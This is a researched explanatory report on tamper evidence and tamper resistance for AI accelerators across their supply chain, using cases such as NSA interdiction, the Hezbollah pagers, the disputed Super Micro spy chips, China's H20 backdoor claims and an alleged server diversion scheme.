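# Tamper evidence and tamper resistance in the physical supply chain of AI accelerators

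## What the two terms mean, and the route an accelerator takes

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models, together with its memory and the circuit board that carries it. Nvidia's data center GPUs are the best-known kind, and one sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Between the factory and the data center, it passes through chipmakers, assemblers, freight companies, installers and repair technicians, most of whom work for different firms in different countries. Any of them could in principle alter the hardware, copy secrets out of it, or deliver it to someone who should not have it. Since October 2022, when the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, delivering one to the wrong customer may also be illegal.

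Engineers have two main ways of protecting equipment on such a journey. *Tamper evidence* means that interference leaves a trace which an inspector can find afterwards. For example, anyone can tear the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle, but the buyer can see the tear. *Tamper resistance* means that interference is difficult, slow or expensive, as it is with a bank safe. Some devices go further and have *tamper response*, which means that they sense interference and then erase their secrets or shut down. This technique is older than modern electronics. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of a standard textbook on security engineering, mentions mechanical cipher machines that lost their key settings when someone opened the case.

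The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave finer definitions in its *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), which it later retired. The draft defines tamper detection as a device's automatic finding that someone has tried to get in, tamper response as the automatic action that follows, and tamper evidence as an outward sign of the attempt that a human operator can observe afterward. Its glossary has no entry for tamper resistance. The closest entry is "strong", defined as "not easily defeated", which fits the concept because resistance is a matter of degree, naturally measured by what it would cost to get through.

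This is also why specialists tend to avoid the word "tamper-proof". The International Organization for Standardization's standard for devices that hold cryptographic secrets (ISO, 2007) states that absolute security is not achievable in practice. The stated goal in NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. Anderson says only that the best modules in banking and government withstand all *known* types of physical attack. Some documents still use the word, though. ISO/IEC's *Physical Security Attacks, Mitigation Techniques and Security Requirements* (2015) gives "tamper proof" its own clause, alongside "tamper resistant" and "tamper evident". *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses the word in quotation marks for hardening so thorough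 that physical inspections become less necessary.

### Keys, signatures, firmware and the root of trust

Intruders who attack a piece of hardware are often after a key. ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) defines a key as a sequence of symbols that controls a cryptographic operation, such as scrambling or unscrambling data. Whoever has the key can perform the operation, and in practice nobody else can. Many systems pair a private key, which the owner keeps secret, with a public key, which the owner can give to anyone because deriving the private key from it is computationally infeasible.

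To sign a file digitally, the owner of a private key uses it to compute a signature over the file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from that owner and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that the contents are sound, because a maker can also sign flawed or malicious code.

Firmware is low-level code, stored in a device, that starts and runs the device's hardware. An accelerator server has separate firmware for the accelerators, the network cards, the power supplies and the small controller that technicians use to manage the machine remotely. Someone can change firmware without opening the casing, so an unbroken seal doesn't show that the firmware is unaltered. Makers therefore sign their firmware, and many devices use a start-up check called secure boot, which blocks code that lacks an approved signature.

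Every such check depends on the component that carries it out. This chain of dependence ends in the root of trust, a small part of a chip that holds its own secret key and on which all later security checks rely. A common example is the Trusted Platform Module, a chip found in laptops, phones and servers, which Anderson says supports secure boot and hard disk encryption. A root of trust can also sign statements about the device and the code it has loaded, which is called attestation. If someone extracts the key, they can forge these statements, which can then no longer be trusted. Even checks that seem to be done purely in software therefore depend on the physical protection of the root of trust.

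### Four levels of casing

The clearest public scale for physical protection is FIPS 140-3, a 2019 NIST standard for cryptographic modules. These are sets of hardware and code that do cryptographic work inside a defined boundary. US and Canadian federal agencies use the standard when they buy equipment to protect sensitive but unclassified information. Accredited independent laboratories test each product, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly validate the results.

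The standard contains almost nothing about casings and refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012, for the details. A third edition came out in February 2025, with a new annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation, but NIST names the 2012 text as the basis of its programme. The security testing firm atsec (2019) summarises the requirements on one page. The table below gives the physical requirements from that summary, with their effect on an intruder in the last column.

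| Level | What the casing must have | What an intruder leaves or triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Nothing |
| 2 | An opaque covering or enclosure that shows tampering | A trace, such as a broken seal |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating; protection against direct probing; detection and response on covers and doors; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, or tests for their effects | Erasure of the keys when a cover opens |
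| 4 | Detection and response all around the module; built-in protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; measures against deliberately induced faults | Erasure of the keys, from whatever side the intruder comes |

Level 2 requires little beyond tamper evidence. In the retired 2009 draft, the typical means are seals or coatings that a person has to break to reach the secrets inside, or pick-resistant locks on the doors. Tamper response starts at Level 3, on covers and doors, and surrounds the module at Level 4. Tamper resistance has no level of its own, but it comes in at Level 3 with the strong enclosure, mostly to give the sensors a better chance of detecting tampering. The voltage and temperature requirements exist because a chip can malfunction outside its normal operating range, sometimes in ways that weaken its security.

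The appropriate level depends on how well the site is protected. In the draft, NIST recommended Level 1 for places where guards, locks and procedures already protect the equipment, since a hardened box there may be a waste of money. Level 4 was for places with no physical protection. The draft also set a module's overall rating at its lowest score in any area, so an excellent casing could not make up for weak login controls.

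The steps between levels are also uneven. Anderson found a "huge gap" between Levels 3 and 4 in the 1994 and 2001 versions of the standard, and reported that experts could often defeat Level 3 devices with ease. IBM engineers had proposed six levels, but the US government adopted only the lowest three and the highest. From the 1990s until 2019, many of the better commercial products aimed for a level between 3 and 4, which the industry called "level 3.5" or "3+", although no certificate existed for it. Buyers still come across equipment certified under the 2001 version, but those validations moved to a historical list on September 21, 2026, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*.

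NIST says that conformance is not enough to make a particular module secure, and leaves it to the operator to judge whether the protection suffices. An accelerator as a whole is not a cryptographic module, but the block that holds its keys can be one. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists an entry in the programme's guidance for such "sub-chip" systems. A certificate for that block would cover only the block, so the memory next to it, the board beneath it and the server around it would need their own protection.

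### From the foundry to the second owner

Nvidia and AMD design accelerators but do not own the factories that make them. They send their designs to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which builds the circuits in layers on silicon wafers over several months. At this stage, designers worry about altered circuits, copying and overproduction. Anderson describes firms that have their products made cheaply overseas and fear a "third shift", in which the factory makes extra units for the grey market. Some of these firms put a security chip in the product to control how many working units the factory produces.

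The wafer then goes to packaging, where another line, sometimes at another company, cuts it into separate chips and mounts each one on a common base with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI calculations need. A handful of suppliers make this memory, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. At some point in manufacture or testing, the chip also receives its own secret key. Until then it has no cryptographic way of proving which chip it is, and afterwards the reliability of that proof depends on how carefully the key was handled when it was installed. The 2015 ISO/IEC specification has a clause on factory-installed keys for this reason.

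An assembler then solders the package to a circuit board with its power components and firmware storage. A server maker fits the boards, often eight accelerators to a machine, into a chassis with processors, network cards and management controllers from other suppliers. The buyer is now trusting dozens of companies, and most of the parts that could carry an implant (a component or piece of code secretly added before delivery) are outside the accelerator itself.

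Finished servers travel by truck and aircraft, through warehouses and customs, and this is where packaging and seals have their most obvious use. Tamper response is harder to use here, because an alarm that treats deep cold as an attack will go off in an aircraft hold, where the temperature can fall to −40 °C. Anderson's group bought cryptographic modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. Designers have to accept either some missed attacks or some legitimate shipments destroyed by false alarms.

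At the data center, the buyer's staff or contractors unpack the machines, mount them in racks and update the firmware. This is the natural time to check seals, serial numbers and signatures, because the buyer is seeing the equipment for the first time and can still return it. The building's barriers, sensors and alarms give the machines some protection once they are installed.

Repair undoes part of that. When accelerators fail, technicians legitimately open the casing and break any seal on it. Unless someone records the visit and applies a new seal, the broken one can't show whether anyone else has opened the casing. Anderson calls the maintenance engineer the difficult opponent for makers of bank security modules, because an engineer can come back. Early modules had a lid switch that wiped the keys whenever the crew changed a battery, and bank staff then had to reload the keys. Two departments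 were each supposed to hold half of a master key, but busy managers often gave both halves to the engineer.

The last stage is resale, which is the hardest to monitor. A second owner receives a machine with an unknown history, and the maker and the government may not know that it has changed hands. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) reported that exporters and US officials had no reliable way of knowing who held AI chips after export. Diversion, meaning delivery to a person or country other than the declared one, typically begins with a legal sale to an approved buyer. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while uncovering one and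 adding it to the US blacklist can take years.

The two CNAS papers are about AI chips and deal mainly with what happens after export. For the earlier stages, the useful public documents are more general. The 2015 ISO/IEC specification, which its publishers confirmed without change in 2025, has clauses on development, packaging, verification of deliveries and operation. The life-cycle part of FIPS 140-3 requires delivery procedures at Level 2 and above, and the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 has an annex on manufacturing. All three are about cryptographic modules and share the premise ISO stated for banking devices, that security depends on every phase of a device's life and that procedures have to catch what the hardware fails to prevent.

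### Whom the protection is against

The foil on the medicine bottle protects a patient against a stranger who opened the bottle in the warehouse. It doesn't stop the patient from reselling the tablets, because the patient can tear the foil. The foil will also be intact if the manufacturer put in the wrong tablets.

An accelerator has the same three possible adversaries. Tamper evidence works well against an adversary between maker and buyer. The maker and buyer are on the same side, so the maker can tell the buyer what an untouched machine looks like, and the buyer wants to know. The intruder has limited time and must leave everything looking normal.

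A buyer who later controls the machine is a much harder opponent. Export controls, and any scheme for enforcing rules through the chip itself, have to deal with this kind of adversary. The buyer has the hardware in private for years, and perhaps has spare units to practise on. CNAS warns that makers of commercial security features do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The distinction matters a good deal for tamper evidence, because a broken seal gives a cheating owner reason to worry only if they care about being caught, for example because they want to keep buying chips.

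By Anderson's account, hardly anyone paid for serious smartcard security while the cards were mainly phone SIMs, because a subscriber who broke into a SIM could only charge calls to their own account. Satellite television changed that by giving customers a reason to attack their own cards. In 1993 broadcasters encrypted *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had been receiving from British satellites. Nobody in countries such as Germany could buy it legally at any price, so keen engineering students tried to break the cards. Many pay-TV cards also shared one secret key, so breaking a single card let pirates make any number of copies, whereas breaking a bank card exposes one account. Likewise, the harm from extracting an accelerator's secret depends heavily on whether it compromises only that unit or all the others too.

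Sometimes the buyer distrusts the maker, or a government behind the maker. The CNAS paper on the supply chain describes the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency that was meant to improve security but contained a back door for government officials. Seals and signed firmware don't help in such cases, because the suspected party controls the seals and the signing keys. The buyer needs a check that does not depend on the maker, such as an independent examination of the design or code.

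Attackers also differ in skill and money, whatever their position. IBM engineers proposed a scale in 1991, still cited today, that sorts attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders, and funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists. Anderson considers it dated, because outsiders can now rent equipment that used to belong to the funded organisations. Some laboratory instruments for work on chips rent for about a hundred dollars an hour.

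### When a trace is worth having

Tamper evidence is useful only if an intruder cannot undo the trace or copy the thing that bears it. Someone who can buy the same foil can open the bottle, reseal it and leave no evidence. The same is true of a printed label on a crate. A good seal therefore has a feature that is hard to reproduce, and its owner keeps a record of that feature where the intruder cannot reach it.

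Tamper evidence also depends on someone inspecting the device and knowing what to look for. Banks used to send a guard along with the engineer who serviced their security modules, and Anderson remarks that it is a bit much to expect a minimum-wage guard to judge whether a specialist is repairing an exotic machine with the right tools. Timing matters as much as competence. In the Malaysian case, the 2,400 chips were there on the day the inspectors looked. For accelerators abroad, CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible, so the protection depends partly on inspectors having access.

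Tamper evidence is useful only if someone acts on it, as the military does when couriered cryptographic keys are stolen. After the Walker family had sold US Navy key material to the Russians for over twenty years, engineers set out "to reduce the street value of key material to zero", in Anderson's phrase. They used devices designed to prevent keys from being extracted, and packaging that made theft obvious, such as the "tattle-tale containers" for paper keys. The packaging worked because a navy that knows of a theft can cancel the keys before the enemy uses them. A data center operator is in a weaker position, because a buyer who has waited months for a pallet of servers has a strong incentive to accept it even if a seal is scuffed.

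Tamper resistance has to hold even when nobody is watching, which is hard because the attacker chooses the time and place, can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, and gets better tools every year while the device stays the same. Tamper response helps a little by giving the attacker fewer tries, but only while the sensors have power and can distinguish an attack from cold weather in transit. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could build adequate tamper evidence and "tamper-proofing" into AI chips with eighteen months to four years of work.

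## Equipment altered before delivery: the public record

The public record contains only a few cases of someone secretly altering electronic equipment before it reached its buyer, and the evidence for them is uneven. Internal papers document interceptions by the US National Security Agency (NSA), and nobody disputes that pagers exploded across Lebanon in September 2024. Bloomberg's reports of extra chips in American servers have been disputed since 2018. A Chinese regulator voiced suspicion of an Nvidia accelerator in 2025, but no supporting evidence has been published.

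Bloomberg's reporters distinguished *interdiction*, in which spies manipulate a device in transit, from changes that spies seed at the very beginning, in a passage reproduced in Firmware Security's blog post *Bloomberg* (2018). Seals and packaging can reveal only interdiction, because changes made at the factory are already in the device when it is sealed.

### Routers and servers in transit

On December 29, 2013, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA was intercepting deliveries of computers. It cited internal documents about the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, which AP said specialised in "the toughest of targets". The NSA would not answer the magazine's specific questions, according to Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA’s Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*.

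The NSA's own description of altering equipment in transit became public in May 2014 in Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide*, which drew on documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had copied. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an item by a department chief in an internal NSA newsletter, describes how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to targets around the world, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged the equipment and put it back in transit. ("SIGINT" is signals intelligence, or spying on communications.) A photograph showed employees opening a Cisco box.

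*Der Spiegel* published a more complete version in January 2015, which included the result of one interception. Several months afterward, a beacon made contact with the NSA's covert network. The agency had known that the equipment would go into the internet backbone of the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, but analysts learned only after looking around that the company's mobile phone network used the same backbone. They called this "a real coup". The passage, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015), doesn't name the equipment's maker.

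Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama. According to TechRadar's *If the US government tapped Cisco routers*, its general counsel, Mark Chandler, wrote that Cisco does not work with any government to weaken its products. By March 2015 the company was offering to ship equipment to fake addresses. Readers of Schneier's blog soon pointed out weaknesses in this plan. For example, the NSA might have access to Cisco's customer database, or might notice a very large delivery of networking hardware to an ordinary address.

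One reader suggested a measure closer to tamper evidence, in which Cisco would put a unique seal on each unit and photograph it before shipping, so that the customer could compare the seal with the photograph on Cisco's website. The NSA relied on customers accepting a repackaged box as untouched, so this would have worked, but only if the agency could neither copy the seal nor change the photograph. A start-up check might have caught a beacon that changed the signed firmware. To find an added component that did not change the firmware, the customer would have needed a trusted picture of the board.

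### The pagers of September 2024

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. Lebanon's health ministry counted at least twelve dead, including two children, and more than 2,700 wounded. The next day, exploding walkie-talkies killed more than twenty other people. In November, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's spokesman confirmed that Netanyahu had approved the pager operation.

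The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese firm, which said a company in Budapest had made them under licence. The Hungarian government said the company was a trading intermediary with no factory in Hungary. The *New York Times*, citing intelligence officers, reported that it was an Israeli front, which would mean that Hezbollah bought the pagers from its attackers.

Reuters reported that after the pagers arrived, Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners to see whether they set off an alarm, and found nothing suspicious. Axios reported that Israel detonated the explosives in the pagers when it did because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover them.

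Seals would not have helped here, because a hostile supplier's boxes carry genuine seals. A casing that was hard to open would have obstructed Hezbollah's own inspection. The group's best chance of detecting the tampering was probably to buy pagers from an unrelated source, take apart samples from both suppliers and compare them. Even then, someone would have had to recognise an ordinary-looking part as suspicious.

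### The dispute over Super Micro's motherboards

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a server maker in San Jose, relied on contractors in China for many of its motherboards. On October 4, 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to some of these boards during manufacture and had reached almost thirty US companies, including Apple and Amazon. It cited anonymous sources in the companies and the US government.

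Apple (2018) denied this in unusual detail the same day. It said it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never been in contact with the FBI about such an incident, and was under no gag order. It also corrected the number of servers in one part of the story from 7,000 to about 2,000. Its best guess was that the reporters had confused the matter with an infected software driver it had found on one Super Micro server in a laboratory. Stephen Schmidt, the chief information security officer of Amazon Web Services, also denied that the company had found modified hardware (Data Center Knowledge, *AWS, Apple, Supermicro Attack Bloomberg’s Spy Chip Report*).

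Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, called for a retraction and said Bloomberg had not produced an affected motherboard (MacRumors (2018), *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract*). In December the company announced that an outside investigations firm had examined a variety of its boards and found nothing malicious (Fleishman (2018), *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*). It also argued that outsiders could not plant a working chip because no single employee, team or contractor had unrestricted access to the whole design. The Register (2018) thought this argument would hold in most situations, but that a government might go to enormous expense when the customers included Amazon, Apple and the US military. Bloomberg stood by its story (Fortune (2018)).

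In February 2021 Bloomberg followed up with a much longer article, *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), which drew on interviews with more than fifty people. The article reported that in 2010 the Pentagon found unauthorized code in the start-up firmware of thousands of Super Micro servers, and that the code was sending information about the servers' networks to China. It also reported that hackers got into Intel's network in 2014 through an update from Super Micro's website, and that in 2015 the FBI was warning companies about extra chips on Super Micro motherboards.

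This time some of the sources gave their names, but those who described the extra chips had all heard about them from others. Mike Janke, an investor, said two security firms he advised had examined altered boards for the government. Mukul Kumar heard about the chips at a briefing in 2015, when he was chief security officer of the chip designer Altera, which didn't use Super Micro products. Darren Mott, a retired FBI official, heard about them from a colleague. Robertson and Riley acknowledged that no customer had admitted to finding such a chip.

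The only court testimony the article cites about an added chip concerned a different manufacturer, Lenovo. Lee Chieffalo, who had managed a Marine network operations center near Fallujah, testified in a 2010 criminal case that Lenovo laptops sold to the US military contained a chip that recorded what users entered and sent it to China. Lenovo replied that the military had never told it of any security concern.

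Supermicro (2021) called the new article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". It repeated that neither customers nor government agencies had ever told it about such chips. It also cited officials' remarks from 2018, when the director of national intelligence said "we've seen no evidence" of manipulation and the NSA called itself "befuddled". When asked in 2021 about the Pentagon episode, the NSA said it could not confirm that the incident "ever occurred".

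The Intel episode is the best supported. Intel confirmed that in 2014 it found an issue in "non-Intel software" on two of its systems, and said it lost no data. Super Micro recalled that an Intel employee had raised a question that the company could not verify, and said it had since retired the update site. Neither company described altered hardware.

A board with the added chips would be strong evidence, because independent laboratories could take it apart, but nobody appears to have shown one in public in the eight years since the first story. Secrecy could explain some of this, since former officials told Robertson and Riley that the technical details were classified. But secrecy doesn't explain why Apple would issue such a specific denial, which a single leaked board could disprove. The audit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Super Micro didn't answer when Bloomberg asked who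 had chosen the samples. The added chips remain unproven, and the detailed denials make the 2018 claims about Apple and Amazon look doubtful.

If the reports were true, seals would have made no difference in any of the three episodes. A signature check on updates might have protected Intel if the hackers didn't have Super Micro's signing key. It would not have helped the Pentagon if, as Robertson and Riley's sources believed, Chinese intelligence had infiltrated Super Micro's firmware engineering, because the company would then have signed the malicious code itself. According to those sources, a security team noticed the servers behaving oddly on the network, and investigators then looked at other makers' machines and found nothing similar. Finding the extra chips would have required an inspector with the original board design. Mike Quinn, a former Cisco and Microsoft executive, recalled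 Air Force officials telling him that the attackers had made sure the board would pass quality tests.

### The H20 and a buyer who distrusts the maker

In mid-July 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market that is less advanced than the company's best. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, CTV News reported. A backdoor is a hidden means of access.

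Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice. The notice said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". This was a claim about what Nvidia could build, but in the press account quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the claim was that the chips already have location tracking and can be shut down remotely. The regulator published no test result or altered chip to support either claim. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said he was sceptical and pointed to the lack of detail.

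Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips contain no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely. The following week it published a longer answer in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by David Reber Jr. Much of it was aimed at some policymakers in Washington who wanted built-in controls. Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and called such features a gift to hackers. He also wrote that product security requires independent validation, but named no outside body that had examined the H20.

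Nvidia could offer little more than a denial, because its seals, signatures and attestations would pass inspection whether or not the backdoor existed. Cisco could have used seals to reassure its customers because they feared tampering by a third party. Hezbollah didn't know that its supplier was hostile, whereas the Chinese regulator suspected Nvidia from the start.

Readers of Schneier's blog suggested ways to check without Nvidia's help, such as grinding down randomly chosen chips layer by layer and comparing them with known good ones, although every H20 available for comparison also comes from Nvidia. Others noted that a data center can block outside connections to keep out remote commands. A chip that needed regular permission to keep running would then stop, and its owner would notice. This test costs little, but it can't rule out a function that takes effect only after the test ends.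 Another approach is to publish the design of the security parts so that each side can audit them, as in the FlexHEG proposal discussed later.

The suspicion had commercial effects though it was unproven. By August 12, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In an earlier case, the US memory maker Micron failed a Chinese cybersecurity review in May 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from it.

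### Accelerators and the thin record

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented an implant in an AI accelerator. The closest report is from August 2025, when Reuters, citing anonymous sources, said that US authorities had tried to catch smugglers by placing tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. OODA Loop's summary, *Nvidia*, adds that agents normally need a court order for this but sometimes proceed on administrative approval. Nvidia responded that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products.

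Implants nevertheless remain a concern. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reported in October that compromising any one component of an AI system's hardware could let adversaries change a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The article describes a possible attack but does not identify a victim.

So either such attacks are rare or the victims rarely find them. There is a good case that they are rare, because altering hardware is a difficult way to gain access. The attacker has to control the supplier or know which shipment is going where, and every altered unit is physical evidence that someone may find later. Flaws in existing equipment are often easier to exploit, and an attacker who can use them has little reason to intercept a shipment. In August 2026 the security firm runZero disclosed more than a dozen such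 flaws in the management controllers of servers from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei, Super Micro and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Its scans found 86,000 of these controllers exposed to the internet.

No inspection by the buyer exposed the alteration in either documented case. The world learned of the NSA's beacons from Snowden's leak, without which the Syrian case would be missing from the record. Hezbollah learned about its pagers when they exploded. Victims may also keep quiet. Former officials told Robertson and Riley that the Pentagon hid its discovery so that it could study the attackers. The Washington Times (2021) quoted an estimate by US intelligence agencies from the early Obama years that foreign involvement in US technology supply chains would increase the potential for "persistent, stealthy subversions".

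Inspecting a sample doesn't help much if few units are altered. Super Micro shipped about 175,000 servers in the second quarter of 2018. If someone had altered a hundred of them, an auditor who opened a hundred at random would have had about a 6 percent chance of picking even one altered server.

The lack of altered machines found so far is fairly good evidence that many thousands of ordinary servers have not been altered, since so many people handle them that somebody would probably have produced one by now. The NSA, however, altered a few machines on their way to particular customers, and the lack of finds is poor evidence against that kind of operation. An intelligence service interested in an AI company's models would also need to alter only a few machines, and the company would be unlikely to find them by opening a few boxes from each delivery.

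## Diverted servers and moved labels: the Super Micro case

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people associated with Super Micro, accusing them of sending servers with restricted Nvidia accelerators to China. They say the group faked evidence of the servers' location with reused labels, false leases and thousands of replica servers, but they do not claim that anyone altered a chip. The alleged adversary in this case was the buyer, with help from inside the seller.

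### What the prosecutors allege

The three are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice summarizes the case in an announcement headed *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, and cautions that every fact in the indictment should be treated as an allegation.

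According to the department, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Exporting such servers to China requires a US licence, and nobody involved had one.

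Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the department. Press reports often give this figure as the amount smuggled. The department's figure for diversion covers only late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. Company-1 was by then a valued customer. It eventually became one of Super Micro's fifteen largest (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, Fortune).

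The orders worried Super Micro's compliance team, which put shipments on hold and started audits. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment, adds that Chang allegedly helped Company-1 manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false lease agreements suggesting that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

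In August 2025, Super Micro's auditors visited the sites where Company-1 said it was storing the servers. Asia Times (2026) places these sites in Thailand. The auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say that the group had staged non-working replicas there and that the real servers had already left for China.

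Some of the replicas were allegedly used again in December, when a US Department of Commerce officer came to check that the declared buyer still had the exported goods. On December 18, the day before the inspection, warehouse surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Prosecutors also say Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

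The indictment does not name Company-1. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cited unnamed people who said Company-1 was a Bangkok company central to Thailand's national AI effort, and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several final customers. Alibaba has denied any involvement, according to domain-b's *US probes Nvidia chip smuggling via Thailand; Alibaba denies links* (2026).

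### One guilty plea and one denial

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. The March announcement had listed only the first three. Under the plea agreement, Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He remains under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him in September 2027.

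The plea establishes Sun's guilt but doesn't prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and faces up to twenty years in prison. In August, Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the court had moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. EconoTimes reported on December 1 that Liaw's next court date was May 3, 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

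Super Micro is not a defendant. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, Liang (2026) called the company a victim of schemes that "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". Supermicro (2026) announced in August that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the scheme. It also reported no finding that the company had "directly" sold controlled products to "known" restricted parties. These qualifiers matter because the alleged scheme consisted of selling indirectly to a buyer whose customers were hidden. The company dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies.

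Government inquiries into the company are continuing. Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* that by October the company had received subpoenas and inquiries from federal prosecutors, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Commerce Department's export control bureau and foreign governments.

### Why the checks passed

Super Micro and the Commerce Department relied on documents, packaging, labels and visits. Almost all of this evidence came from the party they were checking or had been in that party's possession for months.

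The documents were the easiest to fake. Company-1 stated that it was the end user, and the leases showed that it had space for the machines. A review of paperwork can only establish that the documents agree with one another. After Super Micro's auditor, EY, resigned in 2024, a board member conducted such a review of eleven export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company knew its products might be diverted. If the indictment is right, the scheme was already under way, and Liaw was also on the board at the time.

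The labels failed because they could be moved from one machine to another. A serial number sticker is supposed to link a physical machine to a line in the seller's records, but only glue holds it to the machine, and the glue on these stickers softened in warm air. An inspector who read the number on a replica and found it in Super Micro's records had confirmed only that a sticker with that number was present, whatever machine it was on. According to Asia Times, the reused stickers and packaging allowed the staged stock to match the documents and withstand routine visual checks.

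A sticker that tears when peeled off would have kept the group from reusing it, but that would not have been enough, because a smuggler can also copy the serial number. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that some customers had duplicated the serial numbers of servers they had bought, and that five people involved in smuggling said they had got past recent inspections by Super Micro. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* summarised the report. This weakness was therefore public eight months before Super Micro's auditors counted 2,107 servers in the warehouses.

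The visit would have been the strongest evidence if the inspectors had tested the servers. The replicas didn't work, so starting a handful would have exposed them, but the Justice Department mentions no attempt to do so in its account. Testing a few at a time would have needed only a suitable power supply and some time. There was a plausible excuse for not testing, since the servers were supposedly in storage and a server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts, so running all 2,107 at once would have taken about twenty megawatts.

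Sampling also works much better against smuggling than against implants, because a smuggler makes money by volume and has to hide the absence of many machines. For example, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerator had entered China. If someone had replaced those 74 with replicas, an inspector who turned on five of the 130 at random would have had about a 1 percent chance of picking five genuine ones.

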